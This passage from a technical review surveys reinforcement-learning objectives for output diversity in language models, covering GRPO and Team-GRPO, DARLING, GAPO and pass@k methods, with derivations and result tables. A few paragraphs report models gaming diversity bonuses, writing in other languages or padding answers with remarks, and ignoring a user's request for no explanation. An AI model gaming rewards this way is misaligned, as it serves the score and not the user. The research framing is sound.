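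GRPO with two samples thus moved the model away from public opinion. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer, and this collapse took no more than 50 steps. Groups of four and eight ended only slightly better than the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help, giving errors of 0.508 with two samples and 0.207 with four, both higher than the untrained model's. Team-GRPO, which follows the true gradient, did nearly as well with two samples as with eight. It also had a lower error than GRPO when Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal distances from the untrained model, so its advantage isn't only due to how far training moved the model.

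In theory, Team-GRPO's error should fall to zero, but the theory assumes a policy that can set the share of each answer freely for each question. On an unseen question, the model has to predict how opinion in a country is divided. The remaining error of 0.08 probably reflects the limits of those predictions more than a fault in the update, since Poly-EPO estimates the same gradient in another way and reaches about the same error.

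Gao and colleagues also predicted how much probability each trained model would put on its most frequent answer. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured values correlated at 0.995, and the measured values were on average 0.05 lower. A high correlation is easier to get here because several configurations share a predicted end point and the complete collapses stretch the range. The small average gap is more convincing, and it shows that the formula predicts how concentrated a real model's answers become. It doesn't show that the model has picked the right answers.

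### Sampling a stated distribution

A model can also fail to reproduce a distribution it has been told. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, even though it could usually name a distribution and its parameters correctly.

The most direct remedy is to compare the whole group's answers with the target and give every sample the same score. GRPO provides no learning signal when the whole group shares a reward, so Arabi and colleagues divided 256 samples for one prompt into four subgroups of 64, gave each subgroup a common score and compared the four scores. Each score was the negative of the total variation distance between the subgroup's answers and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

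This repair provably trains towards the wrong goal. It minimises the expected distance between the target and a batch of 64 samples, but even a perfect policy produces batches that miss the target by chance. Suppose one answer has a target share of 90% and 64 rare answers divide the remaining 10% equally. A policy that always gives the common answer has a distance of exactly 0.1, while a policy that matches the target perfectly does worse, averaging 0.1056, because 64 samples can't reproduce such small shares. In training on standard distributions, this reward left the median distance at about 0.55, where it had started.

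Arabi and colleagues instead give each sample its own score, the witness advantage:

Aₖ = 2 × (t(yₖ) − the share of siblings that gave the same answer).

The name comes from a statistical measure of the difference between two distributions, whose "witness function" shows where they differ. Suppose the target shares of answers a, b and c are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a group of six samples contains three a's, one b, one c and one invalid reply. Each a has five siblings, two of which are also a, so it scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The b scores 0.6, the c scores 0.4 and the invalid reply scores 0. If the calculation included the sample being scored, a would make up half the group and each a would score 0. Arabi and colleagues leave that sample out because including it would push the policy towards fewer distinct answers.

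The witness advantage penalizes agreement twice as much as the reward above. This makes an answer's own value 2(t(y) − π(y)). REINFORCE uses only this own value, so it now follows the gradient of the squared distance exactly. Team-GRPO gets the same expected update from the original reward.

Arabi and colleagues nevertheless used the witness advantage as a reward within GRPO, which subtracts the group average. They prove that the expected update is then

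−((K − 1)/K) ∇ Σ (π(y) − t(y))² + (1/K) ∇ Σ π(y)².

The last sum is the probability that two samples agree, so the extra term makes the policy more concentrated. If no target share is too small, each answer's share settles further from an even split than its target share, and the distance grows by a fraction 1/(K − 2). In the example with four options, groups of 64 would settle at 45.3% for A and 9.8% for D. Groups of four would settle at 55% and 2.5%, and groups of two would again leave only A.

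Arabi and colleagues trained with groups of 64 samples, where the bias hardly matters. Gao and colleagues tested the same method with smaller groups on GlobalOpinionQA. With four samples per group, its error was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. With eight, its error was 0.073 and Team-GRPO's was 0.077, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues tried a version that scores an answer only by whether it is too frequent or too rare among its siblings. With groups of 64, an answer whose target share is 0.1% keeps a positive expected score until the policy gives it a probability of about 1.1%. On distributions with many rare outcomes, this version ended at a median distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full witness advantage. Because the size matters, they also don't divide the advantage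 by the standard deviation.

The main experiment used 80 target distributions from five families, including biased coins and Poisson distributions. It measured excess distance, which is the distance between the model's samples and the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. Excluding the family with many rare outcomes, the median excess distance on the training targets fell from 0.477 to 0.101. On five families absent from training, it fell from 0.589 to 0.376, so the skill transferred only partly.

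Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities fitted the training targets better, at 0.053, but reduced accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 58.4% to 48.2%. Accuracy after training with the witness advantage was 58.3%. The drop is weak evidence against supervised training, because that run used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

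Arabi and colleagues also trained on GlobalOpinionQA together with draws from urns whose contents were described. When the prompt stated the share of each opinion, the excess distance on test questions fell from 0.26 to 0.03, which shows that the model learned to follow percentages it was given. In a harder test, the model had to infer the percentages from the respondent's country or the contents of the urn, and the distance fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

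### Should a model answer like a population?

Matching a population makes most sense when someone will look at many samples together, as in a simulated survey. A chatbot user usually sees only one. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 80% believe that the Earth is round, 10% believe that it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that matched these shares would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. The paper argues that even when every view is legitimate, sampling hides the disagreement it is meant to represent, because each user sees only one view.

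Wagner and Abend would rather have the model describe the distribution of opinion in a single answer and, on factual questions, add what the evidence supports. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly trains one model to include several defensible views in the same answer. Covering the range of views in one answer seems the better aim for a chatbot.

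However, stating a distribution isn't always easier than sampling from it. When Arabi and colleagues asked their untrained model to list outcomes with probabilities, the lists they could read had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. They tested this on only one small model, and the technique's inventors report that it works better with larger ones. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates opinion distributions without such training by obtaining an answer distribution for each of several demographic perspectives and combining them. The estimates are meant for use in areas such as policy design and health guidance.

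Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge other limits of matching a population. If a harmful opinion is common among people, it becomes common in the model's answers, although a designer could first restrict the target to reasonable answers. A general-purpose chatbot also has no obvious population to match, and some uses require predictable behaviour. Durmus and colleagues, whose data the experiments used, decline to say how models should reflect human values. They warn that national averages hide disagreement within a country and that surveys may not represent everyone.

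The reward compares answers one question at a time, so even for simulated surveys it may not measure everything a researcher needs. Suppose half of a population supports both a tax rise and more public spending, and the other half opposes both. A model that answered each question by an independent coin flip would earn the highest possible expected reward. Yet half of its simulated respondents would support one measure and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

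## Case: bonuses for answers that differ

A survey shows how often a model should give each answer, but nobody knows the right shares for jokes, stories or proofs, so a designer who wants variety has to reward answers for differing from each other. Without such a reward, models repeat themselves even when many answers are equally good. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to select one of eight countries. ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 87% of the time.

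### How training narrows a model's output

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't specify how a policy should divide its probability among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that under GRPO, the division depends on chance and the policy's existing tendencies. The policy samples some correct methods more often than others, these methods get more of the updates, and the imbalance grows with each update.

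To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a policy stores one adjustable number per answer and makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The expected update then raises each correct answer's number in proportion to its current probability. If a common correct method starts at 40%, a rare one at 10% and wrong answers at 50%, the first update raises the common method's number four times as much as the rare one's. By the time 99% of answers are correct, the common method is about 30 times as likely as the rare one, up from 4 times, and the rare method has fallen from 10% to 3%.

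Graded rewards push the policy toward a single answer more directly. If one answer scores even slightly higher than all the others, the policy maximizes expected reward by giving only that answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy doesn't prevent this. In theory, the penalty keeps some probability on every answer that the reference policy gives, but that probability may be very low if the penalty is small.

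The narrowing also spreads to problems that the model can't solve. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the answers that two models gave while training on mathematics with an equal number from the untrained models. The models in training solved more problems at first, but the untrained models had solved more by the end. The models in training also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had never solved, where all rewards are zero and GRPO gives no correction. The updates on solved problems must have changed how the models answered the unsolved ones.

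### Three ways to reward difference

DARLING, a method from Meta, multiplies quality by difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The reward is

rₖ = q(yₖ) × (the share of siblings that differ in meaning from sample k),

where q is the quality score. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of the two differs from two of its three siblings and keeps 2/3 of its quality score. The other two jokes keep all of theirs.

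Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sampling eight answers per prompt. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt are distinct in meaning.

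| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Quality only, GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Quality × difference, dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| DARLING (quality × difference, without dividing) | 55.2 | 5.49 |

DARLING beats ordinary GRPO on both quality and variety, but more than half of its advantage in quality comes from leaving out the division. The gain in variety requires both changes. With a 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING produced 4.26 distinct answers, compared with 2.31 for GRPO and 2.95 before training. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them did almost as well on the smaller model, with a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers.

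On competition mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DARLING's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than GRPO's with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. Its pass@128 was higher by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. The gains were largest on HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions. There, the smaller model's pass@128 was 27% both before training and after GRPO, and 39% after DARLING.

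Part of the gain in mathematics may come from the way DARLING shifts training towards hard problems, which can help even if answers don't become more varied. Correct answers to an easy problem often resemble each other and lose much of their reward, while a single correct answer to a hard problem usually differs from the wrong answers sampled with it and keeps most of its reward.

GAPO, which Anschel and colleagues developed at Amazon, penalises answers that are common in the group. For a choice among L valid options, the reward is

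rₖ = 1 − (f − 1/L),

where f is the share of the group's valid answers that match sample k, counting sample k itself. Invalid answers get −1. Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to pick items from random lists of 4 to 12. They then tested the models on ten lists from categories that were not in the training data.

Anschel and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the choices were from an even split. After training, it fell from 0.43 to 0.06 for the model with 32 billion parameters and from 0.31 to 0.09 for the one with 7 billion. The training also carried over to requests that didn't list the options, such as naming a city. In 500 attempts, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

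Some scores rose and others fell on samples of about 200 questions from standard benchmarks. For grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under exact matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under a more flexible reading of the answers. The training probably changed how the model formats answers more than how well it calculates.

Song and colleagues penalise repeated final answers in mathematics. They calculate the ordinary GRPO advantage from correctness and then subtract

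c × (the number of siblings with the same final answer) / K,

where c is 0.1 or 0.2. Because they subtract the penalty after the group average, its weight is the one it has in REINFORCE, half of the true weight. Gao and colleagues list this method among those that keep only 3/7 in groups of eight, but that figure would apply only if the penalty were part of the reward.

The penalty is too small to discourage correct answers, even though a problem usually has only one correct final answer that samples can share. In a group with both right and wrong answers, their correctness advantages differ by at least 2, while the penalties differ by at most 0.15 in groups of eight. The penalty matters most when all the answers are wrong, because the correctness advantages are then zero. Song and colleagues' counts fit this. On unsolved problems, eight samples contained an average of 5.39 distinct answers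 with the penalty and 4.81 under GRPO. On solved problems, both methods gave 2.28.

Song and colleagues tested two models on two sets of problems and found that the penalty slowed the loss of variety but didn't raise peak pass@32. At the best point of each training run, pass@32 with the penalty was within half a percentage point of GRPO's. By the end of training, GRPO's had fallen more, and the runs with the penalty were 1.4 to 4.8 points ahead.

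### GAPO's argument for the ordinary baseline

Anschel and colleagues feed their reward into GRPO unchanged and argue that this keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Their main condition is that the reward may depend on the sampled answers but must not contain the model's parameters. The reward must also be finite, and any randomness in the scorer must be independent of the parameters. GAPO's reward meets all three conditions, which guarantee an unbiased estimate if each sample is credited with the whole group's reward. But GAPO uses the GRPO advantage instead, and Gao and colleagues point out in reply that its baseline still depends on the sample. They calculate that GAPO, with groups of 32, keeps 15/31 of the penalty's true weight.

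This does little harm in GAPO's task. All valid options are equally good, so no difference in quality offsets the penalty, and halving its weight only slows training. An even split remains a fixed point. If some options were better, the lower weight would move the fixed point towards the best ones. Anschel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward assumes equally valid answers and is harder to extend to trade-offs between accuracy and diversity.

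### Two good answers and no signal

GRPO cancels a diversity bonus in groups of two. Suppose two answers both have a quality q of 0.8, and the reward is q(1 + λd), where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they coincide. With a diversity weight λ of 2, each answer earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they coincide. In both cases, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't favor different answers, even though their reward is three times as high.

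Team-GRPO uses the total reward, which is 4.8 when the two answers differ and 1.6 when they are identical. From this total it subtracts an estimate that doesn't depend on the sample being scored. If the estimate is 3.2, each answer gets an advantage of 1.6 when the two differ and −1.6 when they are identical.

When the qualities are unequal, a larger bonus speeds up the collapse. Suppose answer A has a quality of 0.8, answer B has a quality of 0.6, and the two differ completely. The earlier formula for groups of two gives A a GRPO advantage of 0.1 without a bonus and 0.3 with λ = 2, so training eliminates B three times as fast. Pairs of identical answers have no effect because their advantages are zero.

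With λ = 2, expected reward peaks at 1.40 per answer, when the policy gives A 54% of the time and B 46%. GRPO instead drives the policy to A alone, which yields 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation would make A's advantage 1 for any λ, so the bonus could no longer speed up the collapse to A, but it still couldn't prevent it.

### Four options with known fixed points

Gao and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts that offered four options and asked for a one-letter answer. This let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the bonus was λ times the share of siblings that chose a different option. They trained the model for 500 steps on 128 prompts.

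At a fixed point, the quality f(y) plus λ(1 + α)(1 − π(y)) is equal for all options that survive. For λ = 1, this gives the following shares:

| Method | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 53.7% | 28.7% | 13.7% | 3.7% |

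In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the trained policy ended within 0.018 of the prediction, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. GRPO with two samples put everything on the best option whether λ was 0, 1 or 5. Tripling λ moved GRPO with four samples to Team-GRPO's fixed point, as the theory predicts for a symmetric bonus. The shares were nearly the same on 64 prompts held back from training.

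The agreement shows that a large network can closely match the theory when it has only a few possible answers. It's less informative about open-ended writing, where the model can produce an enormous number of texts and training stops long before reaching a fixed point.

### Open-ended prompts

To test this, Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 WildChat prompts for 150 steps. The reward was q(1 + λD), with λ set to 2, where q came from a reward model and D was the average distance between the numerical representation of an answer and those of the model's other answers to the same prompt. They evaluated the models on 400 NoveltyBench prompts with ten samples each. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of the samples that don't repeat earlier ones, with less weight on later samples.

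| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With two samples per prompt, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 2.65 although the reward included a large diversity bonus. The quality of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04, as one would expect from training on quality alone. Team-GRPO's first answers scored about half a point lower than GRPO's, but it ended with 4.56 distinct answers. It would therefore be better than GRPO only for someone who reads several answers.

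With eight samples, GRPO's utility rose above the untrained model's, but it still lost variety. Team-GRPO's lead in utility shrank from 1.16 to 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81). GRPO had also drifted further from the untrained model in the two-sample runs. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal drift, Team-GRPO still led in utility by 0.84 with two samples and 0.62 with eight.

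As the two-answer calculation predicts, the average distance between answers in GRPO's two-sample groups fell from 0.193 to 0.186 to 0.147 as λ rose from 0.25 to 1 to 2. Under Team-GRPO, also as predicted, it rose from 0.231 to 0.249 to 0.293 as λ rose from 1 to 2 to 4. At its best setting, λ = 1, GRPO reached a utility of 3.83, still below the untrained model's.

The reward model and the benchmark's quality scorer belong to the same family, so they might share preferences that training could exploit. Gao and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, group and score fresh answers to 100 of the prompts. For models trained with two samples, it counted 2.27 distinct answers for GRPO and 4.36 for Team-GRPO. For those trained with eight, it counted 2.81 and 4.15. Team-GRPO also had higher utility, by 0.61 with two samples and 0.26 with eight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted 4.09 distinct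 answers for the untrained model, so Team-GRPO mostly preserved variety that the model already had.

One prompt asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50. The two-sample model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the one trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. The untrained model did about as well as Team-GRPO here, with a utility of 6.42 compared with 6.45.

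### Why larger groups can still gain variety

DARLING and GAPO both increased variety while subtracting the group average, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference is mainly due to group size. Suppose eight answers all have a quality of 0.8, five of them mean the same thing, and the other three each differ from every other answer. Under DARLING, each of the five gets a reward of 0.8 × 3/7 = 0.34 and each of the three gets 0.8. GRPO's advantages are then −0.17 and 0.29, so training favours the unusual answers. In a group of two, answers of equal quality always get the same reward, so both advantages are zero and training favours neither answer.

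DARLING's yes-or-no measure of difference also helps. In exact calculations on small examples, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO with eight samples and this measure reached 93% of Team-GRPO's objective without any change to the bonus. With graded qualities and continuous distances, which are closer to their own NoveltyBench reward, GRPO reached only 70%. DARLING with two samples reached 0% in the same calculations.

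The two sets of experiments also make different comparisons, so their results can both be true. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a weakened bonus works better than no bonus, and Gao and colleagues found that the full bonus works better than the weakened one. Gao and colleagues didn't test competition mathematics, so we don't know how much DARLING's gains there would grow under the true gradient.

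DARLING's result on NoveltyBench calls for some caution because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the benchmark's classifier, so the training reward was close to the test measure. Gao and colleagues trained on a different measure of distance, which may explain part of the gap between DARLING's 5.49 distinct answers and the 3.51 from their eight-sample GRPO. The two teams also started from different models. The improvement in pass@128 is better evidence for DARLING, since that measure depends only on whether answers are correct.

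### What else a bonus can reward

A diversity bonus can reward differences in wording alone, depending on how it measures diversity. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers in its group. On mathematics, the model often raised this score by writing in other languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. With this bonus, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 22.5% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a bonus and 26.9% for DARLING with its classifier.

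Ordinary quality tests can miss this problem. On general prompts, training with the same word-based bonus gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.8%, above GRPO's and close to DARLING's, but on average only 3.59 of ten answers differed in meaning.

A classifier of meaning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user wants a single shop for a leather wallet and no explanation. Before training, the model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, its four answers named three brands, and each answer gave several lines of reasons that the user had asked it to leave out. Two answers named the same brand for different reasons, and the paper counts them as meaningfully distinct, though a user who wanted a shop probably would not.

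GAPO's creative writing tests have a related gap. The average distance between texts rose from 0.20 to 0.41 across eight tasks, but Anschel and colleagues didn't rate the quality of the texts. One of the ten post-training sample dialogues they print contains the line "Did you how was your day?" A single error proves little, but it would improve a score based on distance.

A bonus can also favour worse answers because they are unusual. Under the reward q(1 + 2D), an answer with quality 0.5 and the maximum distance of 1 earns 1.5, while a better answer with quality 0.8 and distance 0.2 earns only 1.12. The designer may want this trade, but the weight λ has to reflect how much quality they are willing to give up for variety.

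In mathematics, unusual final answers are usually wrong. Song and colleagues also tried a bonus for final answers that had been rare throughout training. It helped the models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve their test results, and they suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers were the reason. Giving a bonus of 1 to answers that were unique in their group didn't meaningfully improve results either.

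Designers have several ways to keep models from exploiting these bonuses. DARLING gives a wrong answer in mathematics zero reward however different it is, and GAPO gives invalid choices −1. When Song and colleagues use the bonus for rare answers, they leave the final answer out of the update so the model can't earn the bonus just by writing a different number at the end of the same reasoning.

For creative writing, *Creative Priming* (2026) passes the reward model's score through an S-shaped curve, then multiplies the result by the answer's distance from its siblings. If the curve's scale is one point, an answer two points below the threshold gets a quality of 0.12, and one two points above gets 0.88. The poor answer would have to be about seven times as far from its siblings to get the same reward. Far above the threshold the curve is nearly flat, so differences in reward between good answers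 come mainly from distance. The curve doesn't filter out poor answers that the reward model scores highly.

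## Case: rewarding the best answer in the group

People who can check answers automatically can ask a model for several and keep one that works. A programmer can run ten generated programs through the same tests, and a mathematician can send ten proofs to a proof checker. Failed attempts then waste only computing time. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, measures success in such settings, and several recent methods train models to raise it. For graded rewards, the counterpart is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples.

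### Which prompts and answers gain

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient ∇p times a positive factor. On a single prompt, pass@k training therefore pushes in the same direction as training for one correct answer. Across prompts, it puts almost all the weight on those the model rarely solves. For k = 8, the factor is 7.5 on a prompt with a 1% success rate, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%.

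A policy that could choose its answers freely for each prompt would end up always correct, whatever the value of k. Pass@k rewards variety only when the model can't tell in advance which approach will work. Suppose that algebra solves 60% of the problems, geometry solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. If it gives one answer, it should always use algebra, which solves 60%. A second algebraic answer doesn't raise that figure. Pass@2 is highest, at 76%, when the model chooses algebra for 60% of its answers, but the accuracy of a single answer then falls to 52%.

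With graded rewards, taking the best of several answers also favours risk. Suppose a safe answer always earns 0.6, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A single gamble averages only 0.4, but the best of two gambles averages 0.64 and the best of four averages 0.87. The best of any number of safe answers earns 0.6.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show the same effect in a small example. Their policy draws a number around an adjustable centre. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1. As k grows, the best centre moves closer to 1. More samples then exceed 1 and get no reward, but the best of the k samples is more likely to land just below 1.

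### Averaging over every subset

Giving every answer in a group the group's best reward follows the true gradient of the expected best reward. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing. Walder and Karkhanis instead score subsets of the group. Answers belong to different subsets, so their rewards can differ.

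Their method, PKPO, draws K answers and considers every possible choice of k of them. The policy draws the answers independently, so the best reward in any such subset is an unbiased estimate of max@k. Each member of the subset gets this best reward as credit. Answers outside the subset have no influence on it and get none. Averaging over all subsets reduces the noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. If C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from K, the credit for sample i is

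sᵢ = (1/C(K, k)) Σ (best reward in S),

where the sum runs over the subsets S of size k that contain sample i.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the sum reduces to counting. A share k/K of all subsets contains a given sample. If the sample is correct, all of these succeed and its credit is k/K. If it is wrong, a subset succeeds only when at least one of its other k − 1 members is correct. When c answers in the group are correct, the credit of a wrong answer is therefore

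(k/K) × [1 − C(K − 1 − c, k − 1)/C(K − 1, k − 1)].

With k = 2, four samples form six pairs. Suppose one sample is correct. It belongs to three pairs, all of which succeed, so its credit is 3/6 = 1/2. Each wrong answer also belongs to three pairs, but only the one containing the correct answer succeeds, so its credit is 1/6. For graded rewards, Walder and Karkhanis sort the answers by reward, which lets them compute all the credits without listing the subsets.

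GRPO can use these credits as rewards. Their average is 1/4, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1/4 and each wrong one gets −1/12. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show that subtracting the average keeps the update in the right direction, because the credits already include each answer's effect on the other answers in the group. The subtraction does multiply the size of the update by (K − k)/K, which is 1/2 in the example. When k equals K, the whole group shares one reward again, so the factor is zero.

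Dividing by the standard deviation would undo most of the change, as it does whenever a group contains only two different rewards. It turns 1/4 and −1/12 into 1.73 and −0.58, the same values GRPO gives for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The only remaining difference is that groups with fewer than k wrong answers have no effect.

### Tolerating failure and rewarding it

Walder and Karkhanis say that giving wrong answers positive credit encourages exploration. But the 1/6 credit in the example comes entirely from the correct sibling, and the wrong answers would have to receive more credit than average to become more likely.

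*Poly-EPO* calculates the expected advantages under pass@k after the average is subtracted. If p is the success rate, a correct answer gets (1 − p)^k and a wrong one gets −p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is never positive. At a success rate of 30%, raising k from 1 to 8 shrinks the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.025, and the advantage of a correct one from 0.7 to 0.058. Pass@k training therefore penalizes a wrong answer less when another answer in the group is likely to be correct, but it never favors a wrong answer over a correct one. Max@k never favors a deliberately weak answer either, since replacing an answer with a better one can't lower the best reward in the group. However, it gives the model little incentive to improve a poor answer that would still fall short of the best one in the group.

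The choice of baseline determines how a training step treats wrong answers. In each subset, Walder and Karkhanis's preferred version subtracts the best reward among the other k − 1 members, so an answer is credited only with the amount by which it raises the subset's best reward. Takashiro and colleagues point out that the resulting advantages are never negative, which means the baseline is too low. Their method, MaxPO, averages the best reward over the subsets that contain the answer and subtracts the same average over subsets of equal size that don't. MaxPO's advantages always sum to zero.

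The table shows the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer in groups of four. It leaves out the constant factor k/K to make the methods comparable.

| Correct answers in the group | Leave-one-out, k = 1 | PKPO, k = 2 | MaxPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and −1/3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 and −2/3 | 2/3 and 0 | 1/3 and −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 and −1 | 1/3 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

PKPO and MaxPO have the same expected update, since both are unbiased. PKPO never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. Wrong answers become rarer only because the probabilities must add up to one, and relying on this indirect effect adds noise.

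A simpler correction to PKPO would subtract the average advantage of a sample's siblings, but those advantages depend on the sample itself, because it is one of the answers each sibling is compared with. Takashiro and colleagues tested this version on a small problem with a known gradient. Its error stayed about the same even when they averaged a million batches, while the errors of PKPO and MaxPO kept shrinking.

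They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for pass@2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PKPO, MaxPO raised average pass@256 by 2.4% on the Llama model and 5.2% on the Qwen model, and its estimated gradient variance was 77% lower at the end of the Llama runs. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts. Since PKPO and MaxPO optimize the same objective, the gains show that noise in the update affects the result, but they provide little evidence about whether pass@k is the right objective.

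### What pass@k training achieves

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2 2B, Gemma2 9B and Llama3.1-8B, drawing 16 samples per prompt. They used the MATH dataset and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. For programming, they trained on one set of problems and tested on another. The table shows how the two larger models performed on held-out problems after ordinary training (k = 1) and after training for pass@8.

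| Model and task | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
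| Llama3.1-8B, puzzles | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

In mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8. The puzzles showed no such trade-off. Ordinary training stalled there, and Gemma2-9B found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles over the whole run, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. When successes are rare, giving them more weight can help the model learn from them before it settles on something else, and pass@1 then improves too.

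Larger values of k aren't always better. When k equals the group size, there is only one subset, and the estimate is noisier. Gemma2-9B trained with k = 16 reached a pass@16 of 44.8% in mathematics, lower than with k = 8, even though k = 16 trains directly for pass@16. Training with a bonus for randomness in word choice gave a still lower result of 44.0%.

Walder and Karkhanis also tried starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on single answers and beat it when given several attempts. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the loss in pass@1 by changing the objective during training.

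### Why single answers can get worse

Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss in pass@1 to the parameters that all prompts share. On any single prompt, both objectives push the model in the same direction, but an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. Pass@k training gives the most weight to prompts with low success rates. If the updates that help with those prompts hurt the rest, pass@k can rise while average accuracy falls. In the earlier example, practising geometry helps with the problems that a mostly algebraic model fails, but it makes the model less likely to use algebra on the problems it used to solve.

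To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs. On 500 unseen problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. These changes are measured from the starting model, so they don't show what ordinary training would have achieved. But the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, fell from 0.03 to −0.25, as the explanation predicts.

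Barakat and colleagues also examined two larger models, using only problems that each model solved either very often or almost never. For the rarely solved problems, the gradients tended to point against the average pass@1 gradient. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty probably makes the conflict look stronger than it would be on an ordinary training set. Before raising k, developers can still measure whether progress on their hardest prompts helps or hurts performance on the others.

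### Adding credit for different strategies

Pass@k rewards variety only when it leads to success. Two methods from 2026 reward variety directly, and both credit an answer for what it adds to a set of answers.

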